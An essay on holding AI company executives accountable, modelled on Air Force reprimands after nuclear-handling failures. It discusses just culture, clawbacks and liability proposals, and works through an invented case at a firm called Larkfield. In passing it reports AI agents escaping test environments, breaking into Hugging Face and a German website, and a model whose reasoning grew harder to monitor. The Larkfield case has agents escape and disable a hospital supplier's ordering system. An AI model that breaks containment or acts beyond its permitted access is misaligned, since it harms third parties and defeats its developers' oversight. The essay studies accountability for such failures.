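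Early in 2023, units at Minot failed another surety inspection, and the Air Force relieved two commanders and four of their subordinates (Washington Examiner's *Air Force personnel removed after failed nuclear inspection* (2023)). According to a defense official cited in CBS News' *Air Force relieves six officers after failing safety inspection at nuclear base*, nobody had fixed some of the vehicles and equipment that had failed an earlier inspection. The generals had received their letters in 2008 for similarly doing too little about known faults.

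GAO's 2021 report is still its most recent check on the 2014 recommendations. GAO has since turned to the missiles. In 2025 it warned about the risks of keeping the Minuteman III in service, possibly until 2050, and its *National Security Snapshot* (2026) covers the missile's troubled replacement, the Sentinel.

### Why the reprimands' effect is unknown

The Air Force record shows that disciplining leaders is not enough to prevent oversight failures. The missile force had another serious one within six years of the resignations and letters. It is much harder to say whether things would have been worse without the letters.

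Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of the reprimands on safety. The missile wings moved to a new command, their fourth since the early 1990s. Inspectors became stricter, so inspection failures before and after 2008 are not comparable. Funding also rose, especially after 2014. In March 2014, James listed $22 million of spending for the current year, a request for $455 million for the next and $154 million of other needs. Later estimates of the repairs ran to several billion dollars, according to Physics Today's *Systemic problems found in DOD nuclear weapons programs* (2014). Missile crews at different bases had been sharing a single wrench for attaching warheads, which they sent back and forth by FedEx. That shortage would have hindered any general, reprimanded or not.

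At about the same time as the cheating at Malmstrom, sailors at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, cheated on an exam. Welch and Harvey thought the two scandals had "remarkably common characteristics", above all an exam that could advance or end a career. The Navy had not been through anything like the 2008 reprimands, which suggests that the testing system, rather than the memory of the reprimands, was the main cause of the cheating. This is only one rough comparison, but it is the best reason to doubt that the reprimands created the fear that reviewers found in 2014.

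### Evidence from bankers and executives

Researchers have studied personal penalties in business with better methods, though seldom for safety. The Prudential Regulation Authority published an evaluation of the UK's senior managers regime in December 2020, relying largely on surveys and interviews. About 95 percent of firms said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator, and there was no similar group of British banks outside the regime to compare them with.

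A much better test comes from nineteenth-century New England. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bank managers who stood to lose their own property if their bank failed. New laws then protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Managers who married after it could keep more of their household's wealth if their bank collapsed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878 than the banks of managers who had married earlier.

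The date of a manager's wedding has little to do with the condition of his bank, so the difference probably comes from the personal stakes. The study also offers evidence, at least in this case, against the fear that penalties encourage concealment. Managers with more to lose were less likely than the protected managers to hide losses by rolling over bad loans.

The evidence on modern clawbacks is more mixed. Lilian Chan and three colleagues (2012) found that American companies that adopted them later had fewer restatements, meaning corrections to published accounts. But in 2015 the same team found that managers at such companies made more use of other ways to raise reported profits that clawbacks do not penalise, such as cutting research spending.

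Fewer restatements may not mean fewer errors. A restatement triggers the clawback, so an executive who agrees to one may lose pay. Jonathan Pyzoha tested this in *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?* (2015), an experiment in which financial executives decided whether to accept an auditor's proposed correction. Executives with more pay at risk were less willing to accept it, although a high-quality auditor reduced this effect.

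Penalties seem to work better when the person facing them does not control the evidence, which would explain the contrast with New England. A banker there could delay the collapse of a bad bank but not prevent it, whereas a modern executive has some say over whether a company restates its accounts at all.

Publicity may matter as much as the penalty. The US workplace-safety regulator put out press releases only about fines above a certain size. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, compared the neighbours of workplaces fined just above that cutoff with the neighbours of those fined just below it. A single press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. The press releases named companies, not executives, so this is indirect evidence for publishing a leader's failings, as the Air Force did in 2008.

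### Just culture in aviation and medicine

Aviation regulators learned early that people report more when reporting is safe. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too soon and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

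The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty for it. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. It has since received more than two million reports.

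Safety researchers call this approach a just culture. In a just culture, an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and deliberate violations.

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could face penalties over incidents they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. Parliament then made reports confidential and protected people who filed them within 72 hours, with exceptions for accidents and gross misconduct. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked on the scheme, recorded 980 reports in its first year, against 15 the year before. The increase is surely too large to be explained by controllers becoming more careless, so most of these events must have been happening before without managers hearing of them.

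Amy Edmondson found the same effect in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared drug errors in eight units. The best-led teams had the highest recorded rates, though she had expected them to make the fewest errors. Interviews suggested that nurses on those teams were more willing to talk about mistakes, while nurses under stricter managers kept quiet. Eight units is a tiny sample, but the problem applies to any organisation that rewards managers for low incident counts.

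More reporting improves safety only if someone acts on the reports. Marc Edwards (2018) surveyed American hospitals and found that most had adopted just culture, but found little evidence that it had made them less punitive or safer. Some may have adopted little more than the name and a training course.

Almost all of this research is about frontline staff, such as pilots and nurses. It gives a strong reason not to punish a nurse who reports her own mistake, but very little reason to spare a hospital director who received her report and did nothing. If anything, staff are more likely to keep reporting when they see that leaders who ignore their reports face consequences.

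### Scapegoats

Sanctions can also fall on the wrong people, as when those with less responsibility are scapegoated so that those with more can escape punishment. After the Minot flight, Battema counted 65 people whom the Air Force removed from their posts or barred from nuclear work, none of them above wing level. His figure may be low, since the Air Force told the Senate of about 90 temporary bans alone.

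| Event | People sanctioned | Most senior |
|---|---|---|
| Minot flight, 2007 | At least 65 | A wing commander |
| Taiwan shipment, 2008 | 15 Air Force and two Army officers | The Air Force's head of logistics, besides the two leaders who resigned |
| Malmstrom cheating, 2014 | 79 launch officers and 10 leaders | A wing commander |
| Failed inspection at Minot, 2023 | Six | A group commander |

Most of the airmen sanctioned in 2007 were at fault, and several had skipped checks that would have caught the warheads. But it was unfair to stop with them, because airmen who worked to a lower standard were partly doing what their leaders had told them to expect. A former weapons officer at Minot told Battema that a wing commander had said the nuclear mission would stay, but that the wing would not have to keep up its old proficiency.

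The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force* shows a similar pattern in its Malmstrom totals. About three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants. According to the Observer-Reporter, Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, said that people so junior had probably picked up the cheating when they arrived rather than invented it. Investigators found signs that instructors at the training base in California had taught students to expect help on tests. Yet the Air Force punished no one above the Malmstrom wing. The cheats could also face harsher measures, up to a court-martial, while their leaders faced only administrative penalties, according to Jacobson (2014) in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*.

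Of the four events, only the Taiwan shipment led to sanctions against generals. An organisation that blames its lieutenants will tend to respond by retraining them. The strongest safety argument for what Gates and Donley did may therefore be that, whether or not their letters deterred anyone, they put the blame closer to the people who set budgets, wrote policy and chose which warnings to follow up.

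Scapegoating also discourages people from reporting errors, as a criminal case from Tennessee illustrates. In 2017 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the error at once. The hospital failed to report the error to state regulators as the law required. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced her to probation. Prosecutors charged none of the hospital's leaders. Many nurses said publicly that they would now hesitate to admit a mistake.

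### Getting staff at an AI developer to report problems

An AI developer depends on its staff in a similar way. Outsiders cannot observe test runs, and executives rarely read the logs. If OpenAI punished the employees who misjudged the warning signs of May and June 2026, the next team might avoid looking for such signs. The aviation evidence supports a written promise that nobody will be disciplined for an honest mistake they report promptly. Staff would have to believe the promise, which may be difficult at a company that dismissed three safety researchers before it announced a sanction against any executive.

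Executives need different treatment because they strongly influence what the company discloses. The clawback studies suggest that cutting their pay whenever the company discloses an incident would be unwise. A penalty for failing to pass on or act on a report would be safer, particularly if staff could file reports directly with a board committee that keeps its own copies. Executives could not then delete the evidence or benefit from its absence.

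The penalty would also have to be large enough for executives to notice. New England's bankers stood to lose much of what they owned. Hudson lost 4 percent of a year's pay at Qantas, which is unlikely to change behaviour in the same way.

Boards would also have to get used to seeing high incident counts. The 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reportedly disclosed to California could mean that its controls are poor, that it counts carefully, or both. A rival that reports two such losses may be much safer, or its staff may have learned that people who report more are punished.

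## The argument from the military precedent, premise by premise

The case for sanctioning AI executives who have broken no law, on the model of the Air Force's letters, comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some activities are so dangerous that the people in charge should oversee them more carefully than the law requires.
2. Handling nuclear weapons is one of them, and there the US military sanctions leaders for poor oversight without charging them with an offence.
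3. Frontier AI, meaning the development of the most capable general-purpose models, is like handling nuclear weapons in the respects that matter here.
4. Someone has the authority to impose such a sanction on an AI executive.
5. The sanction would cost enough to change how executives behave.
6. So AI executives who oversee safety badly should face such a sanction, even if they have broken no law.

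Premise 2 only describes what the military does. An established practice can be a bad one, so the argument also depends on Gates and Donley having been right to discipline those officers. The better reason to think they were right is fairness, since nobody can isolate the letters' effect on safety. The generals had taken charge of the weapons and their parts, and several had left known faults uncorrected.

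### Why not just change the law?

One reply to Premise 1 is that legislators should write stricter rules for dangerous activities and build institutions to enforce them, because a leader's fear of a letter of reprimand is a poor substitute. Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, points out that nobody builds food safety on the hope that a chief executive has "strong personal feelings about salmonella". Responsible executives leave and cautious founders change their minds, so she wants rules, independent oversight, liability and institutions that still work when the person at the top has poor judgment.

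David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026 with a similar message. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought the company was not taking enough care.

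The legal scholar Martin Petrin holds an academic version of this view. Courts have traditionally held a company liable by finding a person whose act or state of mind they could attribute to it. Petrin (2026) explains in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that this gets harder when harm arises from interactions among AI agents, staff and company processes. He would have courts ask whether the organisation as a whole met a standard of care.

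These are good reasons to want rules, but they don't make sanctions on leaders unnecessary. American food law has plenty of rules and inspectors, and the owners of an egg company still went to jail over salmonella. Someone also has to keep the checks working. The Minot flight had four layers of them, and all four failed because leaders had let the habits behind them decay. Petrin himself comes close to this position, since he thinks directors and officers may eventually answer solely for "the organizational systems and safeguards that they put in place". Donald held the generals to much the same standard.

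Rules also take time. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) recounts that members of Congress introduced two bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of certain powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports. Both may be worth passing, but a board can write a letter of reprimand this week, while the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to get from proposal to law, as Aguirre (2025) noted in *Keep the Future Human*.

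### Punishment without a prior rule

Under an old legal principle, nobody should be punished for something no law forbade at the time. This lets people know what to avoid and stops those in power from inventing offences for people they dislike. The practice in premise 2 appears to conflict with this principle, since Donley and Schwartz published no test and Hegseth has removed generals without naming a failing.

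The principle mainly protects people from fines and imprisonment by the state. An employer doesn't need a statute to dismiss someone. But a published accusation and the loss of a large block of shares are serious enough that an executive should have been able to foresee them, so some prior rule is necessary, even if it isn't a law.

A safety framework could supply a clear public rule. The technology newsletter Platformer noted after the break-in that OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" of any model with critical capabilities until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Platformer thought the attack seemed to fit the framework's description of such a capability, because the models had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. It asked OpenAI whether the model qualified and got no answer. If it did, OpenAI's rule called for a halt. But the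 promise was made by the company as a whole, so a board that wanted to sanction somebody would also have to know whose job it was to order the halt.

### Missiles and models

The comparison in premise 3 is easiest to attack on handling rules. The B-52's radar navigator clearly committed a breach by skipping most of a required check, but AI developers have no equivalent checklist. Competent people can disagree about whether an improvised message board is reason enough to stop a test, so it is hard to tell a careless leader from one who made a defensible decision that turned out badly.

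A philosophical objection goes further. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. When an autonomous system acts in ways its maker could not foresee, the maker lacked the control that blame usually requires. Krook adds the problem of "many hands", in which so many people and systems contribute to a bad outcome that no single person is clearly responsible.

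But some of the relevant rules were settled long ago. In *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026), Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science and a persistent critic of the industry, wrote that good cybersecurity practice would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Robinson said that AI companies don't know how to take the care he wants, "but other people do". And most of the generals' failings in 2008 were failures to follow up on faults in their own areas. Those had little to do with checklists, and a manager in any industry can fail in the same way.

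An executive does not have to predict exactly what an agent will do to be held accountable, just as a defendant in a negligence case does not have to predict the exact harm. Toner (2026), one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, wrote a week after OpenAI's disclosure that AI developers had long expected such an incident. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it had not known they might. Kajunju was discussing a federal hacking statute that requires knowledge. His argument is shaky there, because knowing that agents might break in somewhere is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular computer. But it is very hard to dispute that later companies' executives have been warned.

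The problem of many hands is really an argument for leadership responsibility, and Donald's remedy for it was to put one authority in charge.

The remaining difference is that an AI executive who stops a test may well lose customers to a competitor, a risk that an Air Force general who stops work for a week does not face. At a Senate hearing in September, several Republicans also worried that the United States would fall behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). These pressures make careless oversight easier to understand, but they also give an executive more reasons to be careless than a general has, so a sanction has more to counteract.

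### Terms that executives never accepted

Premise 4 is formally true at most developers, because their boards can dismiss the chief executive. The objection is that executives never agreed to answer for oversight in the way officers do when they take a command. An executive's employment contract may not include such a commitment.

Some executives have accepted more than this suggests. Altman used to cite the board's power to fire him as a reassurance, telling Bloomberg that "no one person should be trusted here". Fortune (2023) recalled this two days after the board fired him, shortly before he was reinstated. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment, whose text, according to Roll Call, holds "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely. However, an executive who signs for a company has not thereby agreed to give up their own shares.

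So the objection is valid for shares that executives already hold on other terms, but not for future grants. A board can put a safety condition into the next grant, and an executive who dislikes it can turn the grant down. But the board can't insist on the condition if the chief executive controls the votes, as at Meta and SpaceX.

### Executives too rich to care

An AI executive faces no promotion board that would read a letter of reprimand, and doesn't need a pension. If the executive has a fortune in shares, a bonus cut may be smaller than an ordinary day's change in their value. On this view, premise 5 is false for the people the argument is about.

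That objection is strong against copying the letter itself but weaker against sanctions in general, because a board can take away things a rich executive cares about, such as large amounts of unvested shares, the power to approve a launch, or the job. A published account of what the executive failed to do may also matter to someone who has to recruit scarce researchers.

### Liability, prison or new management

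The best-known advocates of holding AI executives to account mostly want something harsher than a reprimand. Tsetis wants personal legal liability. His best argument is that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held personally responsible, while one who takes a reckless risk with the public's safety usually isn't. He also thinks personal liability makes leaders insist on hearing about problems early, before anyone plays them down, which was his experience at a supplements company. The Air Force's missile crews had nearly the opposite experience, so the effect probably depends on whether leaders have more to fear from the problem or from the report of it.

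Besides Anthropic and xAI, his investments include Positron AI, a computing company, and Lila, which uses AI for scientific research. Liability could slow these companies down, but he also believes accountability earned his supplements company its customers' trust, and more trust in AI would be good for his portfolio. Most of the conduct he would punish involves a leader who knew of a risk or ignored people who did. He would mostly not punish leaders who should have known of a risk but didn't, though Gates held such leaders accountable.

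In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that criminal law can already do much to hold AI executives accountable. He expects ordinary disasters rather than human extinction: agents that hack a city's traffic signals and cause crashes, falsify a drug trial, or wreck a bank's records. He would welcome sensible regulation but doesn't trust the present federal government to provide it, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits.

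His comparison with drunk driving is a good moral argument, but it fits the law poorly. Police can arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody, because a statute makes driving drunk a crime in itself. No statute makes careless AI testing a crime, so a prosecutor would usually have to wait until it caused harm. Even a break-in by AI agents might not be enough for a prosecution. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not pursue such cases under the main federal hacking law as it stands. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

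Two senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, want to change that law. They have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agents could hack, according to 葉 (2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Murphy said that executives could go to jail. The bill would make "should have known" part of a criminal law for civilians, which is further than the Rome Statute goes.

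Others would make companies easier to sue instead of holding executives accountable. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a bill to help third parties sue AI developers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators at the September hearing to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes whether or not it was careless.

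Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would combine the two approaches. Under his plan, a company that builds a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be strictly liable for the harm it does. A company could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre wants personal liability because suits against companies take years and are likely to end in fines "that are inconsequential to these companies". He doesn't think liability of any kind is enough, and expects preventing large disasters to depend mainly on regulators. Gross negligence requires much worse conduct than the test Donald used, so most of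 the generals would probably not have been liable under it.

Marcus wants OpenAI to replace Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, and would not trust the company until it did. He suggested receivership as a model, in which an outsider runs a failing company until its main problems are fixed. He also asked Congress to investigate. An inquiry could examine two of his reasons, because they concern specific decisions. OpenAI released its Astra model even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it reportedly knew for weeks that its agents had hijacked a German website before the public found out. Another of his reasons, that Altman can't be trusted, is much harder to test fairly.

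This resembles what Gates did to Wynne and Moseley and has the same weakness, because a successor under the same commercial pressure may make the same decisions. Marcus seems to recognize this weakness. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he objected that chief executives with "enormous financial conflicts of interest" make the release decisions, and again called for independent scientific panels to review models, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs.

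### Three executives at Larkfield

An invented case shows how the four conditions of leadership responsibility (area, authority, warnings and time) would apply to an AI developer. Larkfield, the developer, tests its AI agents in an isolated environment. On 3 March a monitoring tool raises an alert that some of them have reached the internet. The engineer on call sends a written report to Ames, who runs evaluations. Ames reads it, but the results are due on Friday, so she lets the run continue and tells nobody. On 9 March the agents break into a hospital supplier and disable its ordering system for two days. Larkfield compensates the supplier, and no executive has broken a law.

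Birk runs infrastructure, which includes the isolated environment, and started the job nine days before the alert. Cole has been chief executive for three years. She never heard about the alert, but she had received an internal review's recommendation the previous October, and again in January, that alerts also go to someone outside the testing team. She postponed the change both times.

| | Ames, evaluations | Birk, infrastructure | Cole, chief executive |
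|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The test run | The environment that leaked | The company's reporting lines |
| Authority | Could stop the run | Could repair the environment | Could send alerts to a second person |
| Warnings | A written report of this escape | None that reached him | Two reviews that described the weakness |
| Time | Six days | Nine days in the post before the alert | Five months from the first review |
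| Sanction | Published reprimand, loss of the post and some unvested shares | None, but 30 days to report on the environment | Published reprimand, forfeited shares, reduced authority for a year |

Ames should lose her post because she knew about a live danger and had the power to end it. Six days was plenty of time to stop a test, though not much to reform a department. Cole's failing is less dramatic but arguably explains more of what went wrong, since her delay left Ames as the only person who could act. Cole keeps her job because she can repair the reporting lines faster than a newcomer could, which is roughly why Burg and Close kept theirs. A board that took no action beyond removing Ames would repeat what the Air Force did after the Minot flight.

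Birk satisfies two of the conditions and fails the others. Battema's broad version of accountability would still remove him from his post, because the leak was in his area. That seems wrong after nine days, though it would seem right if he had gone nine months without testing the walls. The engineer reported the alert promptly and should not be punished.

The hospital supplier's losses do not affect these decisions. If the agents had only read a weather forecast, Ames and Cole would deserve the same reprimands, though the board might never have heard about the alert.

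#### What Cole would have to lose

Cole has $1 billion in Larkfield shares, of which $200 million has not yet vested. A general whose house, savings and future pension are worth $3 million in total would lose 10 percent of that wealth if a reprimand cost $300,000 in pension, the figure that the lieutenant colonel's lawyer gave for his client. The table shows actual pay cuts as percentages of Cole's fortune, and the amount the general would lose at the same percentage.

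| Penalty | Amount | Share of Cole's $1 billion | Same share of the general's $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's at Qantas | About $163,000 | 0.016 percent | About $490 |
| Nadella's at Microsoft | $5.46 million | 0.55 percent | About $16,400 |
| Stumpf's at Wells Fargo | About $69 million | 6.9 percent | About $207,000 |
| One that matches the general's loss | $100 million | 10 percent | $300,000 |

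A penalty the size of Hudson's would probably be trivial to Cole. To match the general's loss in proportion to her wealth, the board would have to take half of her unvested shares. That sounds excessive for postponing a change to the reporting lines, but Finland sets speeding fines by the driver's income for the same reason, and rich drivers there have received very large fines.

Even after losing $100 million, Cole would have $900 million and her daily life would be the same, whereas the general would notice the smaller pension every month. Money alone therefore can't make the two sanctions equal, but the loss of authority might come closer. For a year, Cole can't restart a halted test or approve a release without a board committee's consent. A chief executive who wants to build the most capable model before anyone else would probably mind that more than losing the shares.

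### What a workable scheme needs

The Larkfield decisions were easy because the case included all the facts. A real board would have to arrange in advance to get them.

It would need named responsibilities. If Larkfield had never written down who could stop a run, Ames could say that the escape was an infrastructure problem and Birk could say that it was a testing problem, and both would be partly right. A single page naming one executive for the test runs, one for the environment and one for the reporting lines would settle this. The page should also give the date each executive took on the responsibility, so that nobody has to argue later about how long Birk had been responsible.

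A published standard would answer the complaint about punishment without a prior rule. A short one could require whoever receives a credible report that agents have left a test environment to stop the run within an hour, and allow only someone outside the testing team to restart it. Under that rule, the board wouldn't need to decide whether Ames judged reasonably on 3 March. The standard should also give leaders who receive a warning about the whole system, as Cole did, a deadline to act on it or explain in writing why they won't.

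The inquiry has to be independent of anyone it might criticise. Cole can't choose the investigators or decide what they may read, because they have to examine her own delay, among other things. A board committee could hire them and give them the right to interview staff and see messages. Without that independence, the people who speak for the company also control what comes out. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Brockman avoided journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating. He may have had nothing more to tell them, but outsiders had no one else to ask.

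Executives also need a right of reply before the board decides, with access to the evidence against them and more than the three days an Air Force officer gets. The directors who hear the reply should not be the ones who made the accusation. Suppose Ames produces a message in which Cole's office told her the Friday deadline was not negotiable. She would still have been wrong to keep quiet, but Cole would bear more of the responsibility.

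Finally, the board should publish the executive's post, the failing, the sanction and the reason it went no higher, much as Battema recommended for the Air Force. It should also publish the decision about Birk, to show staff that being in charge when something goes wrong is not enough to end a career. The same rule should apply when the company removes its head of safety. A chief executive who wanted to remove a cautious head of safety would then have to state a failing publicly, and the staff who had worked on the tests would know whether it was true.
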